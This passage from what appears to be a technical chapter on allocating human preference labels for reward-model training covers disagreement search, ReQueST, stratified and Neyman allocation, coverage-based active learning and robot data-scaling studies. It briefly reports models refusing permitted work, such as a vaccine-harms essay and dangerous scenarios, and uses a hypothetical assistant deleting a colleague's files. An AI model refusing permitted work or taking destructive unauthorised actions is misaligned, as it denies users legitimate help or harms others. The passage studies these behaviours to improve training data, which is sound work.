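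The researchers then checked whether disagreement pointed to problems in the rules. They had three language models judge answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. In a random sample of the scenarios, the judges flagged all five answers as non-compliant or ambiguous 1.1% of the time. In scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly, the figure was 5.1%. More varied answers should be more likely to include an acceptable one, so the increase suggests that the specification contradicts itself or is unclear in some of these scenarios.

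This makes disagreement useful for finding situations where a human answer would settle an open question. It is weaker evidence of where people would be unsure, because language models wrote the scenarios and judged the answers, and pairs of judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

Searching for disagreement misses mistakes that all the models make. For example, every OpenAI model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers read this as breaking the specification's rule that no topic is off limits, but the search would miss it because the models agreed. It would also miss the shared-folder situation if all twelve models would delete the colleague's files. Models also refused to write dangerous scenarios. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues say this left real biological and chemical risks under-represented in their set, so people would have to write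 more of those scenarios.

### Building situations to be informative

Instead of searching a fixed pool, a program can construct the situation it most needs a person to judge. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, do this with a method called ReQueST. It has four steps:

1. An agent takes random actions in the training environment, with no person involved. A generative model learns from the records how episodes start and what each action leads to.
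2. A program uses that model to invent trajectories, meaning short sequences of states and actions.
3. A person labels each step of a trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe. Several reward models train on the labels, and the program goes back to step 2.
4. Once the person is satisfied, an agent plans its actions using the learned reward.

In step 2, the program looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

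J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J(τ) measures how useful a label would be and p(τ) is how likely the generative model considers the trajectory. A larger λ makes the invented situation more realistic.

Each round uses four versions of J. The first favours trajectories on which the reward models' predictions differ. The second favours high predicted reward, which can expose bad behaviour that the models wrongly score as good. The third favours low predicted reward, so that the data include enough unsafe states. The fourth favours trajectories unlike any the person has already labelled.

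One test of ReQueST was a navigation game with a trap in the upper right corner. The agent started at the lower left in training, so it rarely came near the trap, but it started at the upper right in the test. Methods that could ask only about states the agent reached in training detected none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

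Much of this advantage seems to come from the wider pool. ReQueST learned faster than a simpler method that drew random queries from the same generative model in the navigation game and a digit-recognition task, but it clearly performed better only in a car-racing game. When the researchers tested the navigation and digit tasks in the same situations as in training, ReQueST did no better than methods that asked about ordinary experience, and sometimes did worse. It still did better in the car-racing game, even though training and testing used the same starting situations, mostly because ordinary driving gave the other methods little variety and few unsafe states to ask about.

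The labels in these experiments came from simulated users who knew the true reward. Real people may struggle to judge an invented situation. In the car-racing game, the unconstrained queries were incomprehensible, so the researchers had to start from real states and keep the trajectories realistic. In the navigation game, however, they had to set λ to zero, because a realistic trajectory from the training start would never have reached the trap.

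### The team's pool

Suppose the team has 20,000 log entries, about 200 of which are pressured tasks. Contractors and language models write another 600 pressured tasks, which the team sets up in dummy folders and accounts. Pressured tasks now make up 800 of 20,600 candidates, or 3.9%. If the team chose situations for the 2,000 training comparisons at random from this pool, about 78 would be pressured tasks, compared with about 20 from the logs alone. The pool no longer reflects how common each kind of situation is in real use, so the team needs to record where every candidate came from.

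## Splitting the budget among kinds of situation

If the team drew its 2,000 situations at random from the enlarged pool, the number of pressured tasks would depend on how many the contractors and models wrote. In stratified sampling, the team instead chooses how many labels each group, or *stratum* (plural *strata*), gets, then draws situations at random within each group.

### Drawing the strata

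Strata can be based on the topic of a request, the harm a bad answer could do, the format (chat or tool use), or the type of value conflict, such as helpfulness against a rule. Software can also find groups by turning each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and clustering the embeddings. The team defines some strata by topic, such as medical questions and money and law, while its pressured tasks combine a format with a value conflict. Each candidate must belong to exactly one stratum, so the team needs a way to assign candidates that fit more than one, such as a task with medical records in which breaking a rule would help.

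If strata are very fine, each one gets too few labels. Ten topics, four levels of harm, two formats and five types of conflict make 400 combinations, so a budget of 2,000 labels leaves only five for each. Strata can also be too broad. If one in ten tool-using tasks tempts the assistant to break a rule, 400 labels spread over all tool use would include only about 40 such tasks.

Stratifying helps only if the strata differ in something that affects the result. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) estimated the accuracy of image classifiers from small labelled samples, grouping images by the predicted chance that the classifier was right. For one classifier, this took about a tenth as many labels as random sampling to reach the same precision on one dataset and a fifth as many on another, but saved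 none on a third. The gain depended on how well these predictions matched the classifier's actual successes and failures.

For training, strata are useful only if they differ in what the model needs to learn. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* varied one group's share of the training data from 0% to 100%. A model for chest X-rays was equally accurate on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The researchers' explanation is that a group's own labels matter only if the pretrained model represents that group differently from the rest. A model that sorts digits into odd and even can ignore their colour, so it doesn't need examples in red, but it does need examples of both high and low digits. Neither a group's rarity in earlier training nor the model's poor initial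 performance on it reliably predicted whether more labels would help.

A developer can measure this separation before paying for many labels by comparing the embeddings of examples that have the same correct answer but come from different groups. For two large radiology models, the measure correctly predicted that balancing the data by imaging view or procedure would help (by about 3 percentage points) and that balancing by gender or race would do little. All these tasks had only two possible answers, and the study did not test the measure on the data mix of a general-purpose language model.

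### Neyman's rule for surveys

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum a share of the labels equal to its share of use. This removes chance variation in how many labels each stratum gets, but rare strata still get few. The team's pressured tasks, for example, get only 20.

The statistician Jerzy Neyman (1934) worked out which split gives the most precise estimate of a population average. Let W_k be stratum k's share of the population, S_k the standard deviation within it, and n_k its number of labels. If the strata are large, the variance of the estimate is the sum over all strata of

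W_k² × S_k² / n_k

For a fixed total number of labels, this is smallest when n_k is proportional to W_k × S_k. A stratum whose members are all alike needs few labels, because any one of them represents the rest.

Suppose the assistant's answers are unacceptable for 5% of everyday requests, 10% of medical questions, 10% of questions about money and law, and 60% of pressured tasks. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is √(p(1 − p)), which gives 0.22, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.49. To estimate the overall rate of unacceptable answers from 2,000 labels, Neyman's rule would assign 1,476, 305, 178 and 41 labels to these four groups, in that order. The estimate's variance would be only 3% lower than under proportional allocation.

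The number of labels in a stratum should also be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per label, according to *Neyman allocation*, an entry in the glossary of Poland's statistics office (GUS). If a pressured task took four times as long to judge as anything else, and each label therefore cost four times as much, its number of labels relative to the other strata would halve.

The standard deviations are rarely known in advance. Neyman warned that adjusting for them wrongly can make the estimate less precise than proportional allocation would, and he recommended proportional allocation where a preliminary survey couldn't supply them. *TS-Neyman* (2026) describes a method that estimates the standard deviations from the labels as they arrive and uses them to choose a stratum for each new label. Neyman also cautioned against dropping a stratum that looks unimportant. In a survey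 of Polish workers, districts where only 5% of people were workers could still contain as many workers as districts with 60%, and workers' families in the two kinds of district might live very differently.

Neyman's rule is best for estimating an average but may not be best for training a model. Suppose every contractor prefers stopping to ask over deleting the colleague's files. The standard deviation of their choices in such tasks is zero, so a team that applied the rule to those choices would collect no more labels there, even if the reward model still favoured deletion. A stratum full of near-ties about tone would have the highest possible standard deviation, so it would get many labels that teach the model little. Fogliato and colleagues likewise say that a sample for evaluation should favour cases where the model's performance is most uncertain, while a sample for training should favour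 cases likely to improve the model.

### A rule for training

To split a training budget, the team needs to know how quickly labels reduce error in each stratum. A *learning curve* describes how error falls as labels accumulate, and it often follows a power law:

error in stratum k = a_k × n_k^(−α)

Here a_k sets the height of the curve and α sets how fast it falls. When α is 0.5, quadrupling the labels halves the error. Error that more labels can't remove adds a constant, which doesn't affect the split.

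There is some evidence of such regularity for comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models on preferences that a larger model generated. One formula, based on the amount of preference data and how far optimisation moved the policy from its starting point, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The formula covers preference data as a whole, so the result doesn't show that each stratum has its own stable curve.

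Let w_k be the weight of stratum k in the loss, so that the team wants to minimise the sum of w_k × a_k × n_k^(−α). One more label in stratum k reduces that sum by about

α × w_k × a_k × n_k^(−(1+α))

If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there would lower the loss. At the best split it is therefore the same everywhere, which makes n_k^(1+α) proportional to w_k × a_k. Taking the root gives the rule:

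n_k is proportional to (w_k × a_k)^(1/(1+α))

*Representation Matters* proves this for a slightly richer model, in which the total amount of data also helps every group, but that extra term drops out because the total is fixed. Neyman's rule has the same form, with α = 1 because the variance of an average falls as 1/n, and the square root of W_k² × S_k² is W_k × S_k. If the cost of a label differs between groups, the team divides w_k × a_k by the cost of a label in group k before taking the power.

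Suppose α is 0.5 and a is the same in all four strata, so the power is 2/3. If the weights are the shares of use, raising them to this power gives 0.862, 0.243, 0.170 and 0.046, which add up to 1.321. Everyday requests therefore get about 1,305 of the 2,000 labels (2,000 × 0.862/1.321).

The team's first harm weights were 1, 10, 5 and 10. Suppose it then discusses what an assistant with more access could destroy, and changes them to 1, 5, 5 and 50. Multiplying these by the shares of use gives weights of 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.50, which split the budget very differently.

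| Kind of situation | Proportional | Neyman | Learning curve, shares of use | Learning curve, harm weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 1,600 | 1,476 | 1,305 | 638 |
| Medical questions | 240 | 305 | 368 | 527 |
| Money and law | 140 | 178 | 257 | 368 |
| Tool-using tasks in which breaking a rule would help | 20 | 41 | 70 | 467 |

Even without harm weights, the rarest stratum gets more than three times its proportional number of labels, because the first labels in a stratum remove the most error. But this lowers the predicted average loss by only about 5% compared with proportional allocation. The allocation in the last column halves the predicted harm-weighted loss, but it gives everyday requests 962 fewer labels, which raises their predicted error by 58%. This split is possible only because the team wrote extra scenarios, since its logs contain only about 200 pressured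 tasks.

### Who chooses the harm weights

Harm weights are a moral judgement, so a team could get almost any split it wanted by choosing the weights to suit. Proportional allocation doesn't avoid this problem, because it also implies a choice of weights. With these learning curves, it gives the lowest loss only if a failure in an everyday request is about nine times as bad as a failure in a pressured task (√(0.80/0.01) ≈ 8.9), which few people would defend if it were stated explicitly.

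The choice of weights also has a limited effect, because raising them to the power of 2/3 shrinks the differences between them. Under its first set of weights, the team would have split the budget into 638, 836, 367 and 159 labels. If the new weights are right, that split gives a predicted loss 11% above the lowest achievable, compared with about 100% above for proportional allocation. Giving each stratum 500 labels comes within 2% of the lowest. A team that can't agree on weights can compare a few splits this way and may find one that everyone finds acceptable.

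### Estimating the curves from few labels

The team doesn't know *a* or α either. *Representation Matters* fitted curves to ten groups in five datasets, and its estimates of α for a group's own data ranged from about 0.02 to 0.54, often differing between groups in the same dataset. With the harm weights of 1, 5, 5 and 50, lowering α to 0.1 for every kind of situation would only reduce the number of pressured tasks from 467 to 451. A mistake about *a* matters more. If the curve for pressured tasks is four times as high as the others, they should get 868 labels, and if it is a quarter as high, they should get 216.

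A pilot can help estimate the curves, but the same researchers found that the recommended split can be unstable. They used 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres to fit the curves and recommend a split for a new dataset. In ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a dataset of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. On average, the recommended splits still gave a lower worst-group loss than equal or proportional ones.

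Testing each stratum at a single size can mislead. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) reports that the ranking of data sources for specialising a language model changed with scale, so a source that looks best in a small test may not be best for the full budget.

*Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2020) deals with uncertain curves by collecting data in stages. It fits a power law to each stratum, spends part of the budget, and fits the curves again. On a set of clothing images that started with only 30 examples per stratum, the curves were visibly noisy, but the method still reached a loss of 0.475 after 500 more examples, compared with 0.508 for adding equal amounts to every stratum. Tae and Whang point out that the method needs only the relative heights and slopes of the curves. On another image dataset, simpler splits needed 15% to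 100% more data to reach the same loss.

These experiments used 500 labelled validation examples per stratum, while the team has only 300 comparisons for checking all four strata. At 75 per stratum and an accuracy near 73%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the team would miss most small improvements. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (2022) proposes a less demanding method that estimates only the gain from the next batch, based on how performance changed as earlier data arrived. That estimate would still be noisy here. The team would do better to start with equal values of a, hold back part of the budget, and change the split only if one stratum is clearly lagging.

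### When strata affect one another

The learning-curve rule assumes that labels from one stratum don't change how well the model does in another, except by adding to the total. In practice, they can improve performance in the other stratum (an effect called transfer) or worsen it. When Tae and Whang added photographs of white men to a dataset of faces, the model's loss rose for most other groups but fell for white women. In one dataset of skin images in *Representation Matters*, removing the largest source, which made up over 40% of the training set, improved the model's performance on images from the other sources.

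Refitting the curves in stages partly solves this problem. Tae and Whang limit how much the ratio between the largest and smallest strata can change before the next refit. On clothing images, this reduced the loss to about 0.30, from 0.327 when they used the first set of curves to allocate the whole budget.

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, take a more direct approach with robot demonstrations. For each kind of variation, they measure how extra demonstrations change the robot's success across *all* the conditions it should handle, so the curve includes any effect on the others. The kinds of variation, which they call factors, include lighting, table texture, camera position and distracting objects. The method has four steps:

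1. People or scripts provide a starting set of demonstrations, typically 30 per factor, each of which varies one factor from a standard set-up.
2. For a pair of factors, the researchers remove all the demonstrations that vary them, then add these back in equal steps and train a new policy each time. Four sizes are often enough.
3. They measure each policy's success in conditions that were not in the training data and fit a power law to the results.
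4. They extend each curve to predict the gain from K more demonstrations. The main version spends the whole budget on the pair with the largest predicted gain and divides it evenly between the two factors.

They compared this with three other ways to allocate the same budget. "Equal" assigns every factor the same number of demonstrations. "Greedy" assigns all the demonstrations to the factor with the lowest success rate. Re-Mix, an earlier method, sets the proportions by optimising for performance on the hardest groups. The table gives average success rates over five simulated tasks, such as inserting a peg into a hole.

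| Method | 20 extra demonstrations | 100 extra demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Factored scaling curves | 54.9% | 66.9% |
| Greedy | 50.8% | 58.5% |
| Equal | 48.1% | 55.4% |
| Re-Mix | 45.0% | 47.2% |

The greedy method does worse because a low success rate doesn't mean more demonstrations will raise it. On a real robot arm, factored scaling curves beat the other methods by up to 26 percentage points. That margin is less certain than the simulated results because each policy had only about 15 trials on the arm, and a success rate near 50% over 15 trials has a standard error of about 13 points.

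Putting the whole budget into one pair is risky when the curves predict similar gains. In a simulated pick-and-place task where they did, spreading 20 demonstrations over all the pairs in proportion to their predicted gains raised the success rate from 62.0% to 67.5%. When a real robot had to put a computer mouse in a drawer, one pair's predicted gain was clearly the highest, and spreading the budget lowered the success rate from 58.3% to 31.3%.

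The advantage also faded with larger datasets. In one version of the peg task, Zha and colleagues started from 480 demonstrations instead of 240. When they added 100 more, dividing them by predicted gain led to a success rate of 72.4%, compared with 56.0% for an equal split. When they added 500, the equal split did better, at 63.0% against 59.4%. They attribute the predicted-gain split's lower success with more data to saturation and noisy evaluation. They suggest re-evaluating the policy as data arrives when the budget is large.

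Testing so many policies on a real robot is slow, so they also built curves from the similarity between the policy's embeddings of the training scenes and the target scenes. These curves worked nearly as well as those based on success rates. The team could easily retrain its reward model on different subsets of its comparisons, but it would need a similar substitute for human judgement to compare the results.

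### Reweighting after oversampling

Pressured tasks get 467 of the 2,000 labels, or 23% of the training data, but make up only 1% of use. A reward model trained on this mix might wrongly detect forbidden shortcuts in ordinary requests, much as Anthropic's early models overreacted to anything sensitive.

The standard correction is *importance weighting*, which multiplies each example's loss by its stratum's share of the target distribution divided by its share of the training data. The multiplier is 0.80/0.319, or 2.5, for everyday requests and 0.01/0.2335, or 0.04, for pressured tasks, so one everyday comparison counts as much as 59 pressured ones. On average, the weighted loss matches the loss on ordinary use, but it is noisier. If individual losses vary equally in all four strata, it is about as precise as the loss on 960 comparisons drawn at random from ordinary use.

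These multipliers also discard the harm weights. To keep the weights, the team should use each stratum's share of the harm-weighted loss instead of its share of use. The multipliers are then 1.11, 1.01, 0.85 and 0.95, so the oversampled mix needs almost no correction. For reinforcement learning, the team can still draw the unlabelled prompts from ordinary use, which limits how much the oversampled mix affects the policy.

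Reweighting can't replace collecting the labels. In the experiments in *Representation Matters*, it helped most when a group was nearly absent from the training data, but even then it helped less than a better mix of data. It also made predictions of book ratings worse. If the team kept proportional allocation and multiplied the loss on its 20 pressured comparisons by 50, it would also multiply the influence of the about five labels that a second person would reverse.

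## Covering the range of situations

The split allots 467 labels to pressured tasks, but the pool holds about 800 such tasks, and many may be near-copies. A contractor who has built one dummy folder can quickly write thirty variations on it. A random draw would use labels on many of those variations and might miss a kind of task that appears in the pool only once. Coverage-based selection avoids this by choosing situations to label so that no situation's embedding is far from that of a labelled one.

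### Farthest-first selection

The *covering radius* is the largest distance from any situation in the pool to its nearest labelled neighbour. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) prove that if a model fits its labels perfectly, its average error over the whole pool is at most a constant times the covering radius, plus a term that shrinks as the pool grows. The proof assumes that the probability of each label changes gradually with distance. The number of labels doesn't appear in the bound, so an extra label improves the bound only if it shrinks the radius.

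Finding the set of labels with the smallest radius (the k-centre problem) is computationally hard, but a simple procedure gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible:

1. Start from the situations that already have labels, or from any one situation if none do.
2. Measure how far each remaining situation is from its nearest chosen one.
3. Choose the situation for which that distance is largest, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out.

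Suppose 98 out of 100 situations are requests to tidy the user's own files, all within 1 unit of one another. One of the other two concerns a colleague's files, and the other a payment above the user's spending limit. Each of these two is at least 10 units from every other situation. Labelling ten situations at random misses both with probability (90/100) × (89/99), or about 81%. Farthest-first selection selects one of them by its second pick. After three picks it has labelled both and one of the 98, so the covering radius is at most 1.

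Sener and Savarese tested the method on three image-recognition tasks, labelling thousands of images at a time, and it beat random choice in all three. Random choice beat methods that picked the images the model was least sure of, even when those methods could use the true labels to measure the model's errors. The researchers think this was because such methods pick many similar images in one batch.

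### When the outliers are junk

In the example, the team most needed the two distant situations. But in a real log, the most distant entry could be a pasted error message or a page of random characters. *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with 600 points and a budget of five labels, where farthest-first selection picked only outliers.

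*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) found a related problem in models that answer questions about images. Across five models and four datasets, a wide variety of active selection methods failed to beat random choice. The methods tended to pick groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions that required outside knowledge. Selection worked much better when the pool contained fewer such examples.

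One remedy is to let the method leave a few situations uncovered. Sener and Savarese allowed one in 10,000. The team has only 800 pressured tasks, so it would need a higher limit to leave out even one.

Yehuda and colleagues go further with ProbCover, which fixes the radius and covers as much of the pool as it can:

1. Embed the pool and choose a radius δ.
2. For each situation, count the uncovered situations within δ of it.
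3. Label the situation with the highest count, mark everything within δ of it as covered, and repeat steps 2 and 3.

Their bound applies to a classifier that copies the label of the nearest labelled example. Let the coverage be the share of the pool within δ of a label, and the purity be the share of situations whose neighbours within δ all have the same correct label. Then

error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

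With 90% coverage and 95% purity, the error is at most 15%. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. The method estimates purity by treating clusters in the embedding as if they were labels, then uses the largest radius that keeps the estimate at 95%.

The radius also determines whether the two distant situations in the example get labels. If δ is 1, the first label covers all 98 similar requests, and the next two labels go to the distant ones. If δ is so small that each label covers only about five requests, all ten labels go to the 98. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) makes the choice of radius less critical by replacing the sharp cutoff at δ with a similarity that gradually decreases with distance.

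TypiClust, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, selects typical examples directly:

1. Embed the pool.
2. Divide it into as many clusters as there will be labels, counting both old and new ones.
3. In each of the largest clusters without a label, pick the situation with the smallest average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours.

Both steps 2 and 3 matter. The method did worse when the researchers skipped the clustering, and also when they picked a random or atypical example from each cluster.

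ProbCover and TypiClust avoid junk because junk is usually isolated, but a rare and important situation may be isolated too. The team has already reduced this risk by giving pressured tasks their own stratum, so that choosing recipes doesn't leave fewer labels for them. It can then run farthest-first selection within the stratum and have someone discard the junk before contractors compare any answers, because reading a prompt takes much less time than judging two attempts at a task.

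### Small and large budgets

Hacohen and colleagues found that TypiClust, which picks typical examples, beat the other methods when labels were scarce, but that picking examples on which the model's predictions were uncertain worked better when labels were plentiful. With only ten labels on a ten-class image task, and a training method that also used the unlabelled images, TypiClust's choices led to 93.2% accuracy, an improvement of 39.4% over random selection.

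Choosing uncertain examples still gave poor results with few labels when the uncertainty scores came from a network trained on the whole labelled dataset. A model trained on ten labels may be unable to measure its own uncertainty, but that can't fully explain the poor results.

They offer another in a simple mathematical model. Suppose 80% of situations are easy and 20% are hard, and the error in each group falls exponentially with its labels, but ten times more slowly for the hard ones. Starting from a proportional split of m labels, moving a little of the budget towards the easy group lowers the total error if

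0.8 × e^(−0.8m) > 0.02 × e^(−0.02m)

This holds until m reaches about 4.7. After that, the easy group has little error left to remove, and it is better to move labels towards the hard group.

The general proof holds only if the error falls faster than any power law. If the error follows the power-law curves from the learning-curve rule, the best split is the same at every budget, so no switch occurs. The evidence for switching in real models therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

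Hacohen and colleagues don't specify how large a budget can be and still count as "small". Their small-budget experiments added between one and ten labels per class in each round. If the team's pressured tasks involve 50 rules, 467 labels provide about nine per rule, so the budget may still be small in this sense. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) proposes a test, SelectAL, for choosing the kind of method that suits a given budget. Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) tried to replicate it in *Uncertainty Herding* and got very inconsistent results.

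Their own method removes the need to choose. It selects labels to maximise the average, over the pool, of

(uncertainty about a situation) × (its similarity to the nearest labelled situation)

Early on, the method calibrates the model's confidence against its accuracy. A poor model's uncertainty is then nearly the same everywhere, so only coverage affects the choice. As labels accumulate, the method shrinks the distance over which situations count as similar, and uncertainty becomes the main factor. On several image benchmarks, the method did better than coverage alone when there were few labels, and better than uncertainty alone when there were many. BAL-PM, a method for choosing comparisons for language models, uses a similar mix of coverage and uncertainty.

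### New places or more demonstrations

Robotics offers the most direct evidence on whether to label more situations or collect more labels in each. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) studied two tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its mat. In the main experiment, people used hand-held grippers to record about 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. The researchers trained policies on random subsets of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 environment-object pairs, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations from each pair. They then tested the policies in eight new environments with two new objects each.

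The shortfall from a perfect score fell roughly as a power law in the number of pairs. Extra demonstrations in the same pairs helped at first, but the benefit levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, whether there were 8, 16 or 32 pairs. In a separate experiment, collecting demonstrations with several objects in each environment helped when there were few environments, but made almost no difference when there were 16.

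The researchers then tested this method on two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected 50 demonstrations in each of 32 environment-object pairs in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new environments with new objects. A team with 1,600 demonstrations to collect should therefore spread them over 32 kitchens rather than 8, at least for tasks of this difficulty.

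Each power law was fitted to six data points, so the prediction that a score of 0.99 on the mouse task would take 1,191 pairs is speculative. The results also depended on pretraining. On the pouring task, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03 when the researchers trained the vision model from scratch.

Later work broadly agrees. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026), which trained 76 policies on two other tasks, also found that using more objects reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object, though each new object helped less than the last. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) found that more varied tasks help, but that differences in how people perform the same task can interfere with the policy's learning. According to *The Curse of Precision* (2026), a policy that works in many places may still lack physical precision. *Physical AI* (2026), a review,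 notes that controlled studies of robot data are still rare.

If the same pattern holds for the assistant, the team should spread its 467 labels over many tasks instead of collecting dozens in each dummy folder. But comparisons are noisier than competent demonstrations, so the team should not assume that 50 per situation is the right number for comparisons too.

### Varying several factors at once

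A situation can differ from another in several ways, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Five factors with four values each give 4^5, or 1,024, combinations. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, asked whether a robot could learn the values separately and then handle new combinations of them. They compared several ways of choosing situations, including these:

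- "L" starts from one standard set-up and changes a single factor at a time, always returning to the standard values for the others.
- "Diagonal" changes every factor at once, using only values that have not appeared before.
- "Stair" changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes, so it passes through a more varied set of combinations.

With two factors in simulation, all three did nearly as well as collecting every combination. With five factors, only Stair was much better than random combinations.

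They then had a real robot put a fork in a container, varying the type and position of the fork, the container, and the height and texture of the table. L and Stair each covered every value with only 16 of the 1,024 combinations, with ten demonstrations in each. When the researchers also used a large set of earlier robot data, the policy trained with L succeeded in 59 of 90 new pairings of values, while a policy trained with the same number of demonstrations in the standard set-up succeeded in 22. Without the earlier data, the policy trained with L succeeded in only 28. In two new kitchens, the policy trained with Stair succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the one trained with L in 24, and the one trained without variation in 1.

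Some factors combined poorly. L succeeded in only two of nine cases with new combinations of fork position and table height, which both change how the robot has to grasp. L is also the "equal" strategy that Zha and colleagues improved on by measuring which factors it helps to collect more data on.

Training on every value of each factor may not be enough for a policy to handle new combinations. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a simulated task with four objects, four containers and four buttons, which makes 64 combinations. Training on four combinations that together included every object, container and button led to under 1% success on the others. The researchers then chose 16 combinations in which every *pair* of values, such as a particular object and container, appeared exactly once. A policy trained on these succeeded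 in 78.2% of trials on the remaining 48 combinations, about the same as the 78.6% achieved by training on all 64.

The team could describe a pressured task by the type of rule, the tool, the reason for haste and the possible harm. With four values for each, there are 256 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values. Using only those 16 would save a lot of work if each combination required its own dummy account, but it would miss most three-way combinations. For example, deleting a file may be wrong only if it belongs to someone else, no copy exists and the owner hasn't agreed. A set chosen to cover pairs may never combine all three conditions. Wang and colleagues likewise find that when the right action in one step depends on another step, the data must cover that relationship.

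Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, look at which factors a trained policy ignores. When colour and another part of an instruction pointed to different objects, most of the six robot models they tested followed the colour, and most gave little weight to size. The researchers therefore devoted more demonstrations to the neglected factors. With all five factors varying in simulation, 400 demonstrations chosen this way beat 800 chosen by the L strategy or at random. The main exception was a test with verbs and sizes, where the method reached 51% and random choice reached 68%.

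### Covering what the final policy will do

In the theory of preference learning, "coverage" has a different meaning. It concerns whether the answers that people compared include those the trained policy will eventually give. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure it by the ratio

(probability that the trained policy gives an answer) / (probability that the policy used to collect data gives it)

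Coverage is good if this ratio never exceeds a modest constant. Suppose the trained assistant should stop to ask in half of the pressured tasks, but the current one does so once in 1,000 attempts. The ratio is then 0.5/0.001 = 500. The 467 comparisons contain 934 answers, so there is about a 39% chance (0.999^934) that the assistant doesn't stop to ask in any of them. Spreading the prompts more evenly wouldn't change this.

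How much coverage the team needs depends on the training method. Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail to find the best policy unless the ratio is bounded for every possible policy, while reinforcement learning with a reward model needs a bound only for policies close to the starting one. This is because DPO adjusts probabilities using only the answers in the dataset, and can make an answer that nobody compared more likely as a side effect. Reinforcement learning limits this risk by applying its penalty to the policy's own answers during training. When they added a similar penalty to DPO, it did better at summarisation and on general chat benchmarks.

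*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) expresses doubt that any fixed dataset can provide enough coverage for the strongest models. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows how collecting new answers from the updated policy can improve coverage.

Song and colleagues assume that the prompts in the data come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, so their results don't show which prompts to choose. The data needs both prompts that span the pressured tasks and, for each prompt, answers that include the behaviour the team wants.

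### Choosing sites for field trials

Social scientists face a similar choice when they can run a trial in only a few places but want to know what would happen in the rest. Many multi-site trials use whichever sites volunteer, and *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* (2022) describes the same kind of bias that Allcott found in the Opower trials.

Naoki Egami and Diana Da In Lee's alternative, synthetic purposive sampling, chooses a varied set of sites whose weighted averages closely match the sites left out. For example, a town halfway between two chosen towns in income and age needs no trial of its own. *Externally Valid Selection of Experimental Sites via the k-Median Problem* (2024) presents a related approach that minimises the average distance from each site to the nearest chosen one. This puts less weight on isolated sites than farthest-first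 selection, which minimises the largest distance.

The evidence that choosing sites deliberately works better than choosing them at random is mixed. *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity* (Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, 2024) uses data from South Asia to estimate that policies based on trials at random sites would be much less efficient than those based on trials at the best-chosen sites. Choosing the sites with the largest expected effects also did badly. In a simulation in *AExGym* (2024), however, random choice was better than an optimal design at predicting whether a programme would help or harm at other sites. The optimal design chose sites by their recorded features, so it could help only as far as those features were related to the programme's effects.

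### Distance is not difference in values

Embeddings have the same problem. "Delete the old drafts in my folder" and its French translation call for the same behaviour, but "Delete the old drafts in Sam's folder" may not. If the embedding places the translation farther from the original than it places the request about Sam's folder, farthest-first selection will choose the translation for labelling first. ProbCover might count the request about Sam's folder as already covered. Its purity check wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the clusters it uses in place of labels come from the same embedding.

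Embeddings do contain some information about values. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of survey statements about values form much the same pattern as people's answers, with concern for others far from the pursuit of power. But those statements name the values directly, whereas the request about Sam's folder doesn't mention permission. *Value Entanglement* (2026) finds that some language models conflate moral goodness with good grammar and high price, so a badly spelled request could end up far from a well-spelled one for reasons unrelated to ethics.

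Before relying on an embedding, the team could test it on 50 pairs of situations that differ in one morally relevant fact, such as who owns the files, and 50 pairs that differ only in wording or language. If the situations in the first set of pairs aren't clearly farther apart than those in the second, the team should record ownership, permission and reversibility for each situation and include them in the distance. This works only for facts that someone has thought to record. Embeddings from the team's own reward model would reflect the labels collected so far, but a reward model that has learned only helpfulness may not separate Sam's folder from the user's. The team would need experiments to find out which representations best predict whether a value carries over to new situations.

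## Choosing comparisons by the information they are expected to give

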